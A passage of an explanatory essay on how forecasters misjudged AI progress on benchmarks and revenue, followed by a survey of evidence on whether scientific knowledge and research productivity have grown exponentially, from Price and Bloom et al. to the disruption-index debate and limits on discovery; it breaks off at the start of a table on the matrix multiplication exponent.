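
Both verdicts are reasonable because they measure different things. A website that checks deadlines records a forecast as wrong whether it was six months or fifty years too early. It also overlooks forecasts that were too late, such as the 2024 prediction by researchers that AI would need until 2054 to solve a famous mathematics problem. Their error was far larger than Amodei's is likely to be.

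### What forecasters overestimated

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament who underestimated progress in AI also overestimated progress in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. So the participants weren't simply pessimistic about technology.

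Forecasts that AI would have little early effect on the economy have mostly been right. Todd and most of the other panelists expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and none has appeared. They deserve less credit for this than it might seem, because large economies usually change little over a year or two.

Forecasters nevertheless underestimated AI companies' revenue. The panel's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to reach a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. This is consistent with the unremarkable GDP figures, because $100 billion is about 0.1% of world output. Revenue can double several times before it stands out in the statistics.

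A company can raise a benchmark score by training a better model, and it can sell that model to millions of customers over the internet within days. But making hydrogen cheaper requires factories, and raising GDP requires many other companies to reorganise their work. This difference may help to explain the pattern, though it doesn't explain every case, since forecasters in the Metaculus tournament also overestimated the number of AI papers, which don't require factories.

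### Why benchmarks rose faster than expected

One cause was that forecasters expected a return to an older, slower trend. Todd says he did this himself. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old and new ones. On METR's time horizons, for example, the trend since 2019 gives about sevenfold growth over 18 months, and the faster trend since 2023 gives eighteenfold. A rate halfway between the two gives about elevenfold, which is roughly 40% too low if the faster trend continues. The compromise was still a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, since progress could have slowed.

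Some forecasters also judged tasks by how hard they feel to people. The AI Digest's respondents underestimated progress on Cybench more than on any other benchmark. Epoch AI read their reasons and found that some had ignored the existing trend and argued from the difficulty of the tasks, while others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores that might alarm regulators. Competition mathematics feels very hard to most people, but human difficulty is a poor guide to how hard a task will be for AI. People see and walk without effort because of hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and they struggle with algebra because they have had little time to evolve for it, but AI does not share that history.

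The third mistake is about percentages. Todd admits he hadn't appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. This is easier to see with odds. If a model solves a share p of tasks, its odds of success are p/(1 − p), so a score of 2% means odds of 2 to 98. Suppose the odds double with each step of progress.

| Doublings of the odds | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
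|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2% | 4% | 8% | 14% | 25% | 40% | 57% | 72% | 84% | 91% |
| Two points added each time | 2% | 4% | 6% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 14% | 16% | 18% | 20% |

Someone who sees a gain of two points in the first step and expects the same gain at every step will predict a final score of 20%, but the actual score is 91%. The score crosses the middle of the benchmark's range in a few steps, which can feel like a sudden acceleration even though every step multiplied the odds by the same amount.

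Near the top of the scale, people who extrapolate in a straight line overestimate progress instead. If a score has just risen from 40% to 57%, adding 17 points per step gives 91% two steps later, but the score would be 84% if the odds kept doubling at each step. This may be what happened with SWE-Bench Verified. Some respondents argued that scores rise quickly on the steep part of the curve and forecast 88%, which would have required the odds to grow 2.9-fold in a year, but they grew 1.7-fold.

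Scores on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 94% in September 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings of the odds of a correct answer. The doublings came at irregular intervals, with four at the announcement of o3, about one over the rest of 2025, and four and a half in the first nine months of 2026. A forecaster who thought in odds would have seen that a score of 2% didn't mean decades of work remained, but couldn't have used this method to predict how soon the doublings would come.

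### Tasks that AI can't do yet

Forecasters also can't extrapolate from scores until some exist. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an article for Epoch AI's newsletter, Erdil (2025) distinguishes two ways to forecast AI progress. The first extrapolates from what AI systems can already do. The second starts from how hard a task is in principle, judging by the human brain, the available training data and how easily AI can get feedback. Erdil thinks the first works better for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and the second for tasks it can't do at all. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it can't yet do, so he argues that simple extrapolation will greatly underestimate that value.

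His evidence is a series of forecasts that described the future as a better version of the present. In 2013 the economists Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that a computer could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. Later in the decade, when AI was mostly good at classifying and predicting, a popular book described it as a machine for cheap predictions. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do, which included neither programming nor mathematics.

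Erdil applies the criticism to Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of how much AI will add to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu starts from the 20% of tasks that language models could affect and assumes that automating 23% of those would be profitable, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Companies would save about 15% of costs on these, for a total gain of about 0.7%. The arithmetic is reasonable for the AI of 2024, but it leaves out any task that AI learns to do later.

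For his alternative, Erdil asks how much computing researchers would need to find a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. He puts the upper limit at 10^45 operations, a physical bound on the useful computing that evolution could have done. Researchers have already used between 10^26 and 10^30. If the answer is equally likely to lie at any power of ten in between, and total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, researchers will cover 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten by then, which gives them about a 16 to 20% chance of finding the algorithm. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then adds an unstated amount because human-level AI need not match the brain's efficiency.

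The criticism of extrapolation is stronger than the proposed alternative, which assumes that every power of ten is equally likely. Nobody knows whether that is true, and a different assumption could change the answer a great deal. But the record of scored forecasts fits Erdil's distinction fairly well. The AI Digest's respondents did well on benchmarks where models already had substantial scores, whereas Hypermind's forecasters failed on MATH, where models could hardly do anything. The argument also doesn't imply that AI will transform the economy soon, and Erdil has argued publicly that this will take decades.

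### Is this exponential growth bias?

In most cases where forecasters expected too little growth, the details suggest a cause other than the bias that Wagenaar and Sagaria found in their experiments.

AI revenue is the cleanest test because it is a growing series of numbers, like those in the laboratory studies. Epoch AI concluded from respondents' stated reasons that many had multiplied the starting figure by two or three to account for a year's growth. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold, and the starting figure was already out of date. A person who accounted for only a fifth of the growth, as typical laboratory subjects did, would have predicted about $6 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, so these forecasters compounded correctly but used a growth rate that was too low.

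The 2021 forecasts of MATH scores show a similar pattern. They rose from 12.7% for 2022 to 52% for 2025, or by about 60% a year, so the forecasters clearly expected growth to compound. They failed to foresee a single jump from 7% to 50%, which no smooth curve through the earlier scores would have predicted. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament had no series of numbers to misread when they predicted the year in which an AI would win an Olympiad gold medal.

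Exponential growth bias should also lead people to underestimate growth consistently, but forecasters on Metaculus overestimated computing power and the number of AI papers, both of which had been growing exponentially for years. Reading benchmark percentages as if they rose in a straight line resembles the bias most closely, though it is partly a confusion about the scale. The bias may distort forecasts more when they look decades ahead, because small errors in the growth rate compound for longer, but a date such as 2054 isn't enough to show how a forecaster reached it.

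### From benchmark scores to discoveries

Benchmark questions have answers that somebody already knows, so a high score needn't mean that a model can discover anything. Mathematics now allows a direct comparison between benchmark scores and discoveries. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that the best models solve about 90% of well-defined research problems. Epoch AI keeps a list of 49 open problems, which mathematicians graded in advance by importance. By autumn 2026, AI had solved ten of them, five alone and five with people. These were six of the 22 "moderately interesting" problems, two of the 18 "solid results", one of the six "major advances" and one of the three "breakthroughs". People and AI solved the major advance and the breakthrough together.

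The success rate was therefore 90% on known problems but about 20% on unknown ones. Forecasters who expected this gap to last were wrong. Todd had expected a longer delay between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reported that AI had solved nothing in the top two categories and that the Millennium problems were still beyond it. Both statements were out of date within months. A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), a set of comments by mathematicians, had bet in May that AI mathematics was not about to plateau, and has been right so far.

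In mathematics, people who underestimated benchmark scores later underestimated discoveries, for much the same reasons. This is weaker evidence about other sciences. A mathematician can check a proof without building anything, and an AI can make thousands of attempts for the cost of the computing, while a biologist has to wait for cells to grow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether gains in reasoning will carry over from mathematics and programming to other fields. Forecasts can also be too high where progress depends on physical equipment, as they were for hydrogen and carbon capture.

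Few forecasts about AI in the laboratory sciences can be checked yet. LEAP asked its panelists what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would involve AI, but the answer won't be known until 2030. That answer will be based on a count of papers, which can rise steeply without a similar rise in understanding.

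## Has scientific knowledge grown exponentially?

The numbers of scientific papers and scientists have both grown roughly exponentially for over three centuries, so paper counts may reflect little more than the number of researchers. Measuring what those researchers have learned is much harder, but most attempts suggest that knowledge has grown more slowly than research effort.

### Price's scientific doomsday

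Derek de Solla Price, a physicist turned historian of science, made the best-known early measurements of scientific growth in his book *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth* reports that Price found the number of journals had doubled every 10 to 15 years since the early eighteenth century. Science Surf's *Doubling time* quotes a 1972 estimate that the number of scientists was doubling about every 15 years.

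Price liked to point out that about 87% of all the scientists who had ever lived were at work in the 1960s. This follows from the doubling time. If the number of people entering science doubles every T years and a career lasts L years, the share of all scientists who are still working is

1 − 2^(−L/T)

With T at 15 and L at 45, the share is 87.5%. It stays the same as long as the growth continues, so it would have been the same in 1800. Wang and Barabási (2021), in *Big Science*, still estimate that 80 to 90% of all scientists who have ever lived are alive now.

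Price thought the growth would have to stop. Science had grown about 100,000-fold in three centuries, and in a passage that Today in Science History reprints, he calculated that another hundredfold rise would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog". He put this "scientific doomsday" less than a century away, which is right for a doubling time of 10 to 15 years. His figure implies that one person in fifty was already a scientist, which was far too high even for the United States. If the true share was one in 500, doomsday would come only 3.3 doublings, or about fifty years, later than he calculated.

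Like von Foerster's population formula, the argument shows that a trend must end, but not when. Price expected growth to follow an S-curve. The foreword to a later edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, stresses that he cared more about the coming saturation than about the exponential growth before it.

### Fewer journals than expected, but no fewer papers

Price's exponential trend for journals did fail. *The Big Crunch* (Goodstein, 1994) extended it to the year 2000 and got a million journals, but the world had about 40,000. Price's count included journals that had closed, but this can hardly explain a 25-fold gap.

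The number of papers kept growing nonetheless. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four databases of publications up to 2018. A single exponential curve fitted to all the years doubles every 17.3 years, but several exponentials with different growth rates fitted the data much better.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
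| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |

Growth slowed in a period with two depressions and two world wars, then sped up again. At the latest rate, the literature grew about fifteenfold between Price's book and 2018. Someone counting journals would have concluded that growth was levelling off along Price's S-curve, but the number of papers showed no sign of this.

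Bornmann and his colleagues also tested a logistic curve. It fitted worse than a single exponential for all publications together, but slightly better for the physical and technical sciences. However, they used the cumulative number of papers, in which a recent slowdown could be hard to see. If yearly output suddenly stopped growing, the total would still rise by 4.8% the next year, and a decade later it would still be rising by about 3.3% a year.

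### What papers leave out

The number of papers per scientist has changed little. Clancy's review of the evidence, *Science is getting harder*, reports that papers per author stayed at about two for a century and have risen in recent decades. Larger teams explain the rise, because each member gets credit for the same paper. Bornmann and colleagues cite a study of more than 40,000 scientists which found that, after adjusting for co-authors, individual output had mostly declined.

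The number of papers has therefore grown mainly because the number of scientists has. This supports Chollet's view that progress has been only linear. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, yet he thinks physics may have advanced slightly less between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before.

His explanation is that each discovery in a field takes a certain percentage more effort than the last. If the figure is 10%, each doubling of total effort yields about seven more discoveries, because 1.1 to the power of 7.3 is about 2. If effort doubles every fifteen years, the field produces one discovery about every two years, indefinitely.

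To support this, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random effort requirement between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one at a time and choose the most valuable set of discoveries they can make with 100 units of effort. The first gains 801 points on average, the second 310 and the third 246. The second researcher therefore gets 39% as much as the first, and the third gets 79% as much as the second. These percentages would be equal in an exponential decline, which is what Chollet calls this result. The simulation also assumes that researchers know in advance how valuable each discovery is and how much effort it takes. Chollet admits that he had no data and asks readers to treat the model as something from "a random blog".

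### Can anyone measure significance?

Chollet later added a note saying that data from the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen now supported him. In 2018, Collison and Nielsen showed scientists pairs of Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own field and asked which was more important. In physics, 93 people judged 1,370 pairs, according to Nanopolitan (2018), a blog that described the method. Collison and Nielsen then worked out how often a discovery from one decade would be judged more important than a discovery from another.

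As Clancy describes the results, physicists preferred the discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s, when quantum mechanics took shape, and rated later decades lower. Chemists and medical researchers preferred discoveries from the second half of the century to those from the first, with no clear trend within the second half. Chollet was therefore not quite right when he said in an interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, that the results were flat in every field.

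Respondents judged only which discovery was more important, so the survey can show a decline, as it did in physics, but even a flat result wouldn't show whether progress is linear or exponential. Suppose each decade's discoveries add 20% to what physicists know. Physicists who judge a discovery by its proportional effect on the field would rate all the decades equally, though knowledge was growing exponentially. If they judged by the absolute amount added, equal ratings would mean linear growth.

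Using Nobel Prizes creates a further problem, because the number of prizes hardly changes as science grows. Clancy argues that the best discoveries of the 1980s should have been better than earlier ones, because there were far more papers and scientists in 1980 than in 1950 and the committees had more discoveries to choose from. Yet the judges didn't rate them higher. The argument is reasonable if important discoveries increase in proportion to the number of scientists, but that is part of what the survey was supposed to test.

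Clancy also looks at measures that don't depend on prizes. One is the number of distinct topics in samples of 10,000 topics taken from paper titles. That number rose for most of the twentieth century, then gradually levelled off after the 1970s. Patents that cite research also cite fewer recent papers, down from about four papers under five years old in 2000 to fewer than 3.5 in 2015. Each measure could have another explanation, such as fashions in how people write titles, but they all suggest that scientific progress has slowed.

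### How economists measure research productivity

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb avoided the problem of significance by studying technologies with measurable performance. Their paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) reports that research productivity has fallen sharply everywhere they looked. The detailed figures here are from their 2017 working paper.

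They define research productivity as

growth rate of the technology / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the average earnings of male college graduates, so a budget increase that only matches rising salaries doesn't count as more research. If a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing exponentially, as many economic models assume, the effective number would stay constant.

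For computer chips, the output is the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles about every two years. That is a continuous growth rate of ln 2 / 2, or 35% a year. Bloom and his colleagues added up the research spending of some thirty chip companies and eleven makers of chip equipment. With effort in 1971 set to 1, it had reached 18 by 2014, so

- research productivity in 1971 was 35% / 1 = 35%
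- research productivity in 2014 was 35% / 18 = 1.9%

Research productivity fell 18-fold in 43 years, or about 6.7% a year (ln 18 / 43), halving roughly every ten years.

The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. Counting only the share of each company's spending that matches its chip patents gives an eightfold fall, and a broader count gives a 26-fold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but this is misleading because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971.

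| Area | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips, 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | Growth in yield per acre | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | Drugs approved per year | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Cancer, 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 14-fold | 5-fold |
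| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | Years of life saved | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | Growth in total factor productivity | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Total factor productivity is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The crop figures cover only research on better seeds. When research on pests and weeds is included, research productivity fell only twelvefold for corn and rose for cotton.

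For each disease, the years of life saved equal the share of deaths it causes, times the years of life lost per death, times the percentage fall in its death rate. Bloom and his colleagues had no record of spending on each disease, so they measured research effort by counting scientific publications, much as Chollet recommends. The table counts only clinical trials. If we count all publications on cancer, research productivity fell by only a factor of 1.2. It also rose until the mid-1980s before falling, so the size of the decline depends on the period.

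### Harder to find, or harder to double?

The definition of research productivity makes a great difference for chips. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a note on an early version of the paper, criticizes Bloom and his colleagues for treating exponential growth as normal. By 2014 the number of transistors on a chip had doubled about 21 times, to roughly three million times the 1971 figure. Growth of 35% in a year therefore added about three million times as many transistors as it did in 1971, with only 18 times the researchers. Measured in transistors added per researcher, research productivity rose about 165,000-fold.

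Bloom and his colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The definition suits their purpose of testing models in which a fixed number of researchers keeps the economy growing exponentially.

The choice between percentage and absolute growth hardly matters for crops. Corn's percentage growth more than halved while its yield roughly doubled, so farmers gained about as many extra bushels per acre each year at the end as at the start. But research effort rose 23-fold, so each researcher added far fewer bushels. The decline in medicine is also absolute, because it is measured in years of life saved. The title is therefore fair for corn and heart disease but debatable for chips.

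Research productivity fell 41-fold across the whole economy. This is evidence against another objection, similar to Kurzweil's cascade of S-curves, that new products can keep overall research productivity steady even if research gets harder within each one. Productivity also declined at more than 85% of the individual companies in the study. Nintil, a blog that discusses the paper, adds that in 2020 Böing and Hünermund found the same pattern outside the United States.

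Researchers might also duplicate each other's work, so that twice as many people produce less than twice as many ideas. If only the square root of the number of researchers counts, which is a severe adjustment, the 18-fold fall for chips becomes about fourfold, which is still large. Bloom and his colleagues add that using wages already corrects for hiring less able researchers, as long as those researchers earn less.

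The measure for the whole economy is weaker than the others. Its output includes gains from better management and from workers moving to more productive companies, which have little to do with research. Its input includes spending on films, books and music. It also compares American growth with American research alone, although companies use ideas from other countries too. These flaws could change the factor of 41 a lot, but they can't easily account for the whole 23-fold rise in effort.

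### The burden of knowledge

One proposed reason for the decline is that researchers have more to learn before they can add anything. In 2009 the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the research productivity paper) called this the burden of knowledge. He found that inventors were getting older at their first patent and working in larger teams. If new knowledge doesn't replace the old, each generation must study longer or specialise more narrowly, and narrow specialists need collaborators.

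Longer training can explain only a small part of the fall in research productivity. A scientist who starts at 30 instead of 24 and retires at 65 loses six working years out of 41, or 15%, while research productivity in chips fell by 94%. Most of the fall would have to come from specialisation and teamwork, whose effects are harder to measure. In his interview, Chollet says that the time researchers spend coordinating with each other slows research. He also mentions the price of equipment, since physicists have already done the cheap experiments.

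### Drugs per dollar

Drug research shows that productivity can fall for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. In 2012 Jack Scannell and his colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards.

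Scannell's group proposed several causes. A new drug has to be better than the existing ones, including cheap generics, so each success raises the standard for the next. They compared this to a music business in which every new song must beat the Beatles and the Beatles' records are free. Regulators also demanded more evidence after each safety scandal, and companies spent heavily because they believed more money would produce more drugs. Only the first cause resembles ideas getting harder to find, and even there the difficulty comes from competing with existing drugs, not from the chemistry.

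Eroom's law then stopped holding. In the figures that Bloom and colleagues use, research productivity fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then more than doubled by 2014, to a fifth of its 1970 level. In a 2020 follow-up, Scannell and others dated the turn to about 2010 and attributed it partly to better genetic evidence about what causes diseases. American drug approvals have averaged about 50 a year since 2017, roughly twice the rate of the 2000s. Many of the newer drugs are for rare diseases and need smaller trials. Spending has also risen, so the number of drugs approved per dollar remains far below its 1950s level. Still, anyone who extrapolated the sixty-year decline in 2010 would have been wrong.

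### Are papers becoming less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* that papers and patents had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century, based on 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They measured disruption with the CD index, which assumes that if a paper changes its field, later researchers will cite it and stop citing the older work it built on.

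To score a paper, one looks at everything published in the next five years and counts three groups. F is the number of works that cite the paper but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. Then

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If 10 works cite the paper but not its references, 5 cite both, and 85 cite only the references, the score is (10 − 5) / 100 = 0.05, which is close to the average. Nobel Prize-winning papers average 0.131.

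Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that when a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are zero, so a single citation gives the paper a perfect score of 1. An error in the plotting software left 972,161 papers with that score out of the original charts, though the calculations included them. Holst and his colleagues looked up 100 papers with a perfect score and no listed references, and found that the database had missed references for 93 of them. Such gaps are more common in older records, which makes old science look more disruptive than it was.

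These papers were only 4.3% of the total, but they account for roughly the entire average score. Because they all score 1, they contribute 0.043 to an overall average of 0.040, so the other papers must average about zero.

*Nature* published the critique on 12 August 2026, almost three years after the critics submitted it, according to VUB, their university in Brussels. The published title said data errors "can partially drive" the decline, a weaker claim than the original title made. The journal published a reply the same day.

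In *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, an earlier version of the reply, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) challenge the critics' data. Because the original database isn't free, Holst's group had relied partly on an open one, and about a fifth of the entries that Park and his colleagues could match were not research. They included obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books, none of which would be expected to cite anything. More importantly, when Park and his colleagues reran the original analysis with the critics' correction for missing references, the average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010.

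INSEAD, the business school where Park works, describes this as a large decline, equal to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel laureate's. But in the 2023 study, the average for the physical sciences fell much further, from 0.36 to about zero. The comparison is rough, because the corrected figure also adjusts for other changes, but it suggests that more than three quarters of the original decline disappears after correction. The critics are right that most of the decline came from the data, though some of it remains, as Park's group says.

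Longer reference lists may explain part of what remains. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2023) points out that papers now cite far more sources than they used to. The more references a paper has, the more works cite at least one of them, so R grows and the score moves towards zero. If R doubles from 85 to 170 in the example above, the score drops from 0.05 to 0.027, though the paper is no less original. The Economist reports that a later analysis by Petersen and his colleagues found that disruptiveness may even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

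Park and his colleagues answer that a version of the index without R also declines, and that this version stays flat when they shuffle the citations at random. The second result is weak evidence. In a shuffled network of millions of papers, hardly any paper would cite both a work and one of its references, so B would be close to zero and the score close to 1 in every year, however long the reference lists became.

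They also say that nearly 100 other studies have found a decline, some using measures that don't involve citations. For instance, *The decline of disruptive science and technology* (2021), an early version of the original study, reports that the words in papers and patents became less varied. But many of the other studies use the same kind of citation data and may share its faults. It is also unclear what the score measures. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) describes work by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors, who found that in the social sciences a high score usually reflects missing citations or old ideas under new names rather than a breakthrough.

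If the score does mean something, the average matters less than a 2023 finding that the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same each year (noted in a survey of this literature, *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, 2026). Chollet's account predicts this steady supply of breakthroughs from an exponentially growing number of papers. The average falls simply because ordinary papers multiply, so it would be a mistake to call this a slowdown in science.

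### Exponential progress at an exponential price

Progress has followed different patterns in the areas with good records. Transistor counts grew exponentially for decades, and crop yields rose by about 1.5% a year. American life expectancy has risen in a straight line since 1950, by about 1.8 years per decade. The number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend for most of the period that Bloom and his colleagues studied. In nearly all these areas, research effort grew many times over.

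The research effort needed for a doubling varied even more. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip took about 14% more researchers than the one before, so the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold over 21 doublings. Corn yields doubled only about once while research on corn seeds grew 23-fold.

A rough calculation shows how much the chip industry's progress depended on its growing workforce. It assumes that the difficulty of further progress depends only on how far the technology has come. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, transistor counts would have grown about 1,100-fold by 2014 instead of three million-fold. That is ten doublings rather than 21, and the next doubling would have taken about eight years.

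Research effort across the whole American economy has doubled about every sixteen years since the 1930s, close to the pace that Price thought could not last. His argument still applies if people do all the research. AI systems could keep research effort growing after the number of human scientists levels off, but we can't tell from the past record how much progress each further doubling would bring.

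## Is there a finite amount to discover?

Research may be slowing because discoveries keep getting harder, or because there are fewer left to make. Whether there is a limit depends on what people are looking for. The laws of nature may be few, and physics limits how well some machines can work, but the number of ways to combine existing ideas is practically endless.

### Stent, Horgan and the end of fundamental science

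In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the Berkeley molecular biologist Gunther Stent predicted that scientific progress would end. He started with geography, which must end because the Earth has only so many coastlines and mountains to map. He thought chemists and biologists could go on describing reactions and species for much longer, but that the principles behind them were limited too. Biologists had just worked out the genetic code, and Stent saw three large questions left: how life began, how a fertilised egg becomes an animal, and how the brain processes information.

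He took the great speed of recent progress as a sign that the end was near. This makes sense if the amount to discover is fixed. A field that doubles its knowledge every fifteen years until it is complete will be only half finished fifteen years before the end.

More than half a century later, the questions about the origin of life and the brain are still open, so Stent was at least too early. Biologists have also learned to read and edit genes, and have found that small RNA molecules can switch genes off. Stent could have dismissed all of this as detail, and such a claim is hard to disprove because nobody has defined what counts as a fundamental discovery.

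The science journalist John Horgan extended the argument to all of science in *The End of Science* (1996). In his view, evolution, the big bang, relativity and quantum mechanics are so well supported that later scientists will mostly fill in the gaps. Physicists have proposed deeper theories, such as string theory, but can't test them. Horgan called such work "ironic science" because, like literary criticism, it offers interesting opinions that nobody can confirm.

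A theory that unites gravity and quantum mechanics would be hard to test. The two should become inseparable at energies about a million billion times higher than the largest particle collider can reach. The record collision energy rose from 1.8 trillion electronvolts in the late 1980s to 13.6 trillion in 2022, or roughly tenfold every forty years. At that pace, physicists would need another six hundred years to test such a theory, unless they find an indirect way.

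In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of all the forces by 2020, and Horgan won. But in 1998, two years after his book came out, astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they still don't know why. In 1894, eleven years before Einstein published special relativity, the physicist Albert Michelson said that the main laws of physics were probably all in place. So a sense that a field is complete is weak evidence that it is.

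The philosopher Nicholas Rescher thought that science would slow down without ever finishing. In *Scientific Progress* (1978) he argued that researchers explore the easiest conditions first and then need higher energies, lower temperatures or finer measurements, which all take more powerful equipment. He proposed that routine results rise in proportion to the total effort E, important ones with its square root, and first-rate ones only with its logarithm:

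F = a·log E

Every first-rate discovery then requires total effort to grow by the same factor. If the factor is two and total effort doubles every fifteen years, scientists make one such discovery every fifteen years, which is the steady progress Chollet describes. But if the annual budget stops growing when total effort equals fifty years of research at that budget, the next discovery takes fifty years, the one after that a hundred, and the one after that two hundred.

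This could affect the coming decades more than a final theory of physics would, because research budgets can stop growing at any time. However, the factor differs enormously between fields, as the contrast between chips and corn suggests. Rescher's law cannot predict the pace of discovery in a field until that factor is measured.

### Deutsch and explanation without end

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people will never run out of things to explain. He thinks science advances through explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that nobody can change one part without spoiling the rest. Good explanations also raise new problems. The structure of DNA, for example, showed biologists how a cell copies its genes and left them to explain how it controls which ones it uses. Deutsch adds that no explanation is too deep for people to understand,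 because a brain, like a computer, can in principle run any program if it has enough memory and time.

Even a complete set of physical laws would leave plenty to explain. In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch asks why a certain copper atom sits at the tip of the nose of Winston Churchill's statue in London. Physicists could in principle calculate the atom's path, but a useful explanation would include the war, Churchill's part in it and the custom of honouring leaders with bronze statues. Stent and Horgan could therefore be right about fundamental laws even if there are endless explanations to find.

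The argument about the brain is the most doubtful part, since a computer that can run any program may need longer than the age of the universe to finish some of them. If Deutsch is right, people can eventually find any explanation, but some could take a very long time.

Mathematical knowledge provably has no end. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a list of axioms covers ordinary arithmetic, contains no contradictions and could be printed out by a computer, some true statements about whole numbers cannot be proved from it. A mathematician can add one of these statements as a new axiom, but the theorem applies to the longer list too, so no finite set of axioms can settle all of mathematics.

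This has mattered little to the pace of discovery. A few famous questions can't be settled from the usual axioms, such as whether any infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. But many others had proofs that nobody had found. One was the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, which Anthropic's AI helped to prove in November 2026. Gödel's theorem also guarantees only that there will be more theorems, and Hilton may be right that most of them would interest nobody.

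### Limits on performance

Physicists know some limits on performance exactly. An engine that takes in heat at absolute temperature Th and releases it at Tc can turn at most this fraction of the heat into work:

1 − Tc/Th

In the best gas power stations, the gas enters the turbine at about 1,600 °C. If the surroundings are at 20 °C, the theoretical limit on efficiency is 84%, and the best stations reach about 64%. The first practical steam engines, in the early eighteenth century, managed roughly 0.5%. Engineers have therefore doubled efficiency about seven times, and less than half a doubling is left.

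Communication is similarly close to its limit, the speed of light. In the 1850s, a letter from London to New York and its reply took about three weeks by steamship. A signal now makes the round trip through optical fibre in about 59 milliseconds, and light in a vacuum would take 37. People have halved the time about 25 times, and halving it again would require signals to travel faster than light.

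Other technologies have much more room to improve. When it is 10 °C outside, a perfect heat pump could deliver 29 units of heat to a 20 °C house for every unit of electricity. Ordinary ones deliver about four or five. A known limit therefore helps predict progress over the next few decades only when a technology is already near it.

People can also get around a limit by doing the job another way. The efficiency limit on heat engines doesn't apply to fuel cells, which make electricity without burning the fuel. Video calls have replaced many business flights, though airliners haven't become any faster.

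### The matrix multiplication exponent

Specialists can also work on a problem for decades without knowing where its limit is. Matrix multiplication is a recent example. A matrix is a table of numbers, and computers multiply matrices constantly, including when they run AI models. For two tables with n rows and n columns, the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications. Any method needs at least n² steps just to write down the answer. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that any method can approach, so it must be between 2 and 3.

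In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reports that he had apparently been trying to prove that eight was the minimum. The entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices, so the same method works for larger ones. Each doubling of the matrix width n multiplies the work by seven rather than eight, which lowers the exponent of n from 3 to log2(7), or about 2.807.

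*When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Bill Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, lists most of the later records.

| Year | Lowest exponent achieved | Achieved by |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1969 | 3 | Schoolbook method |
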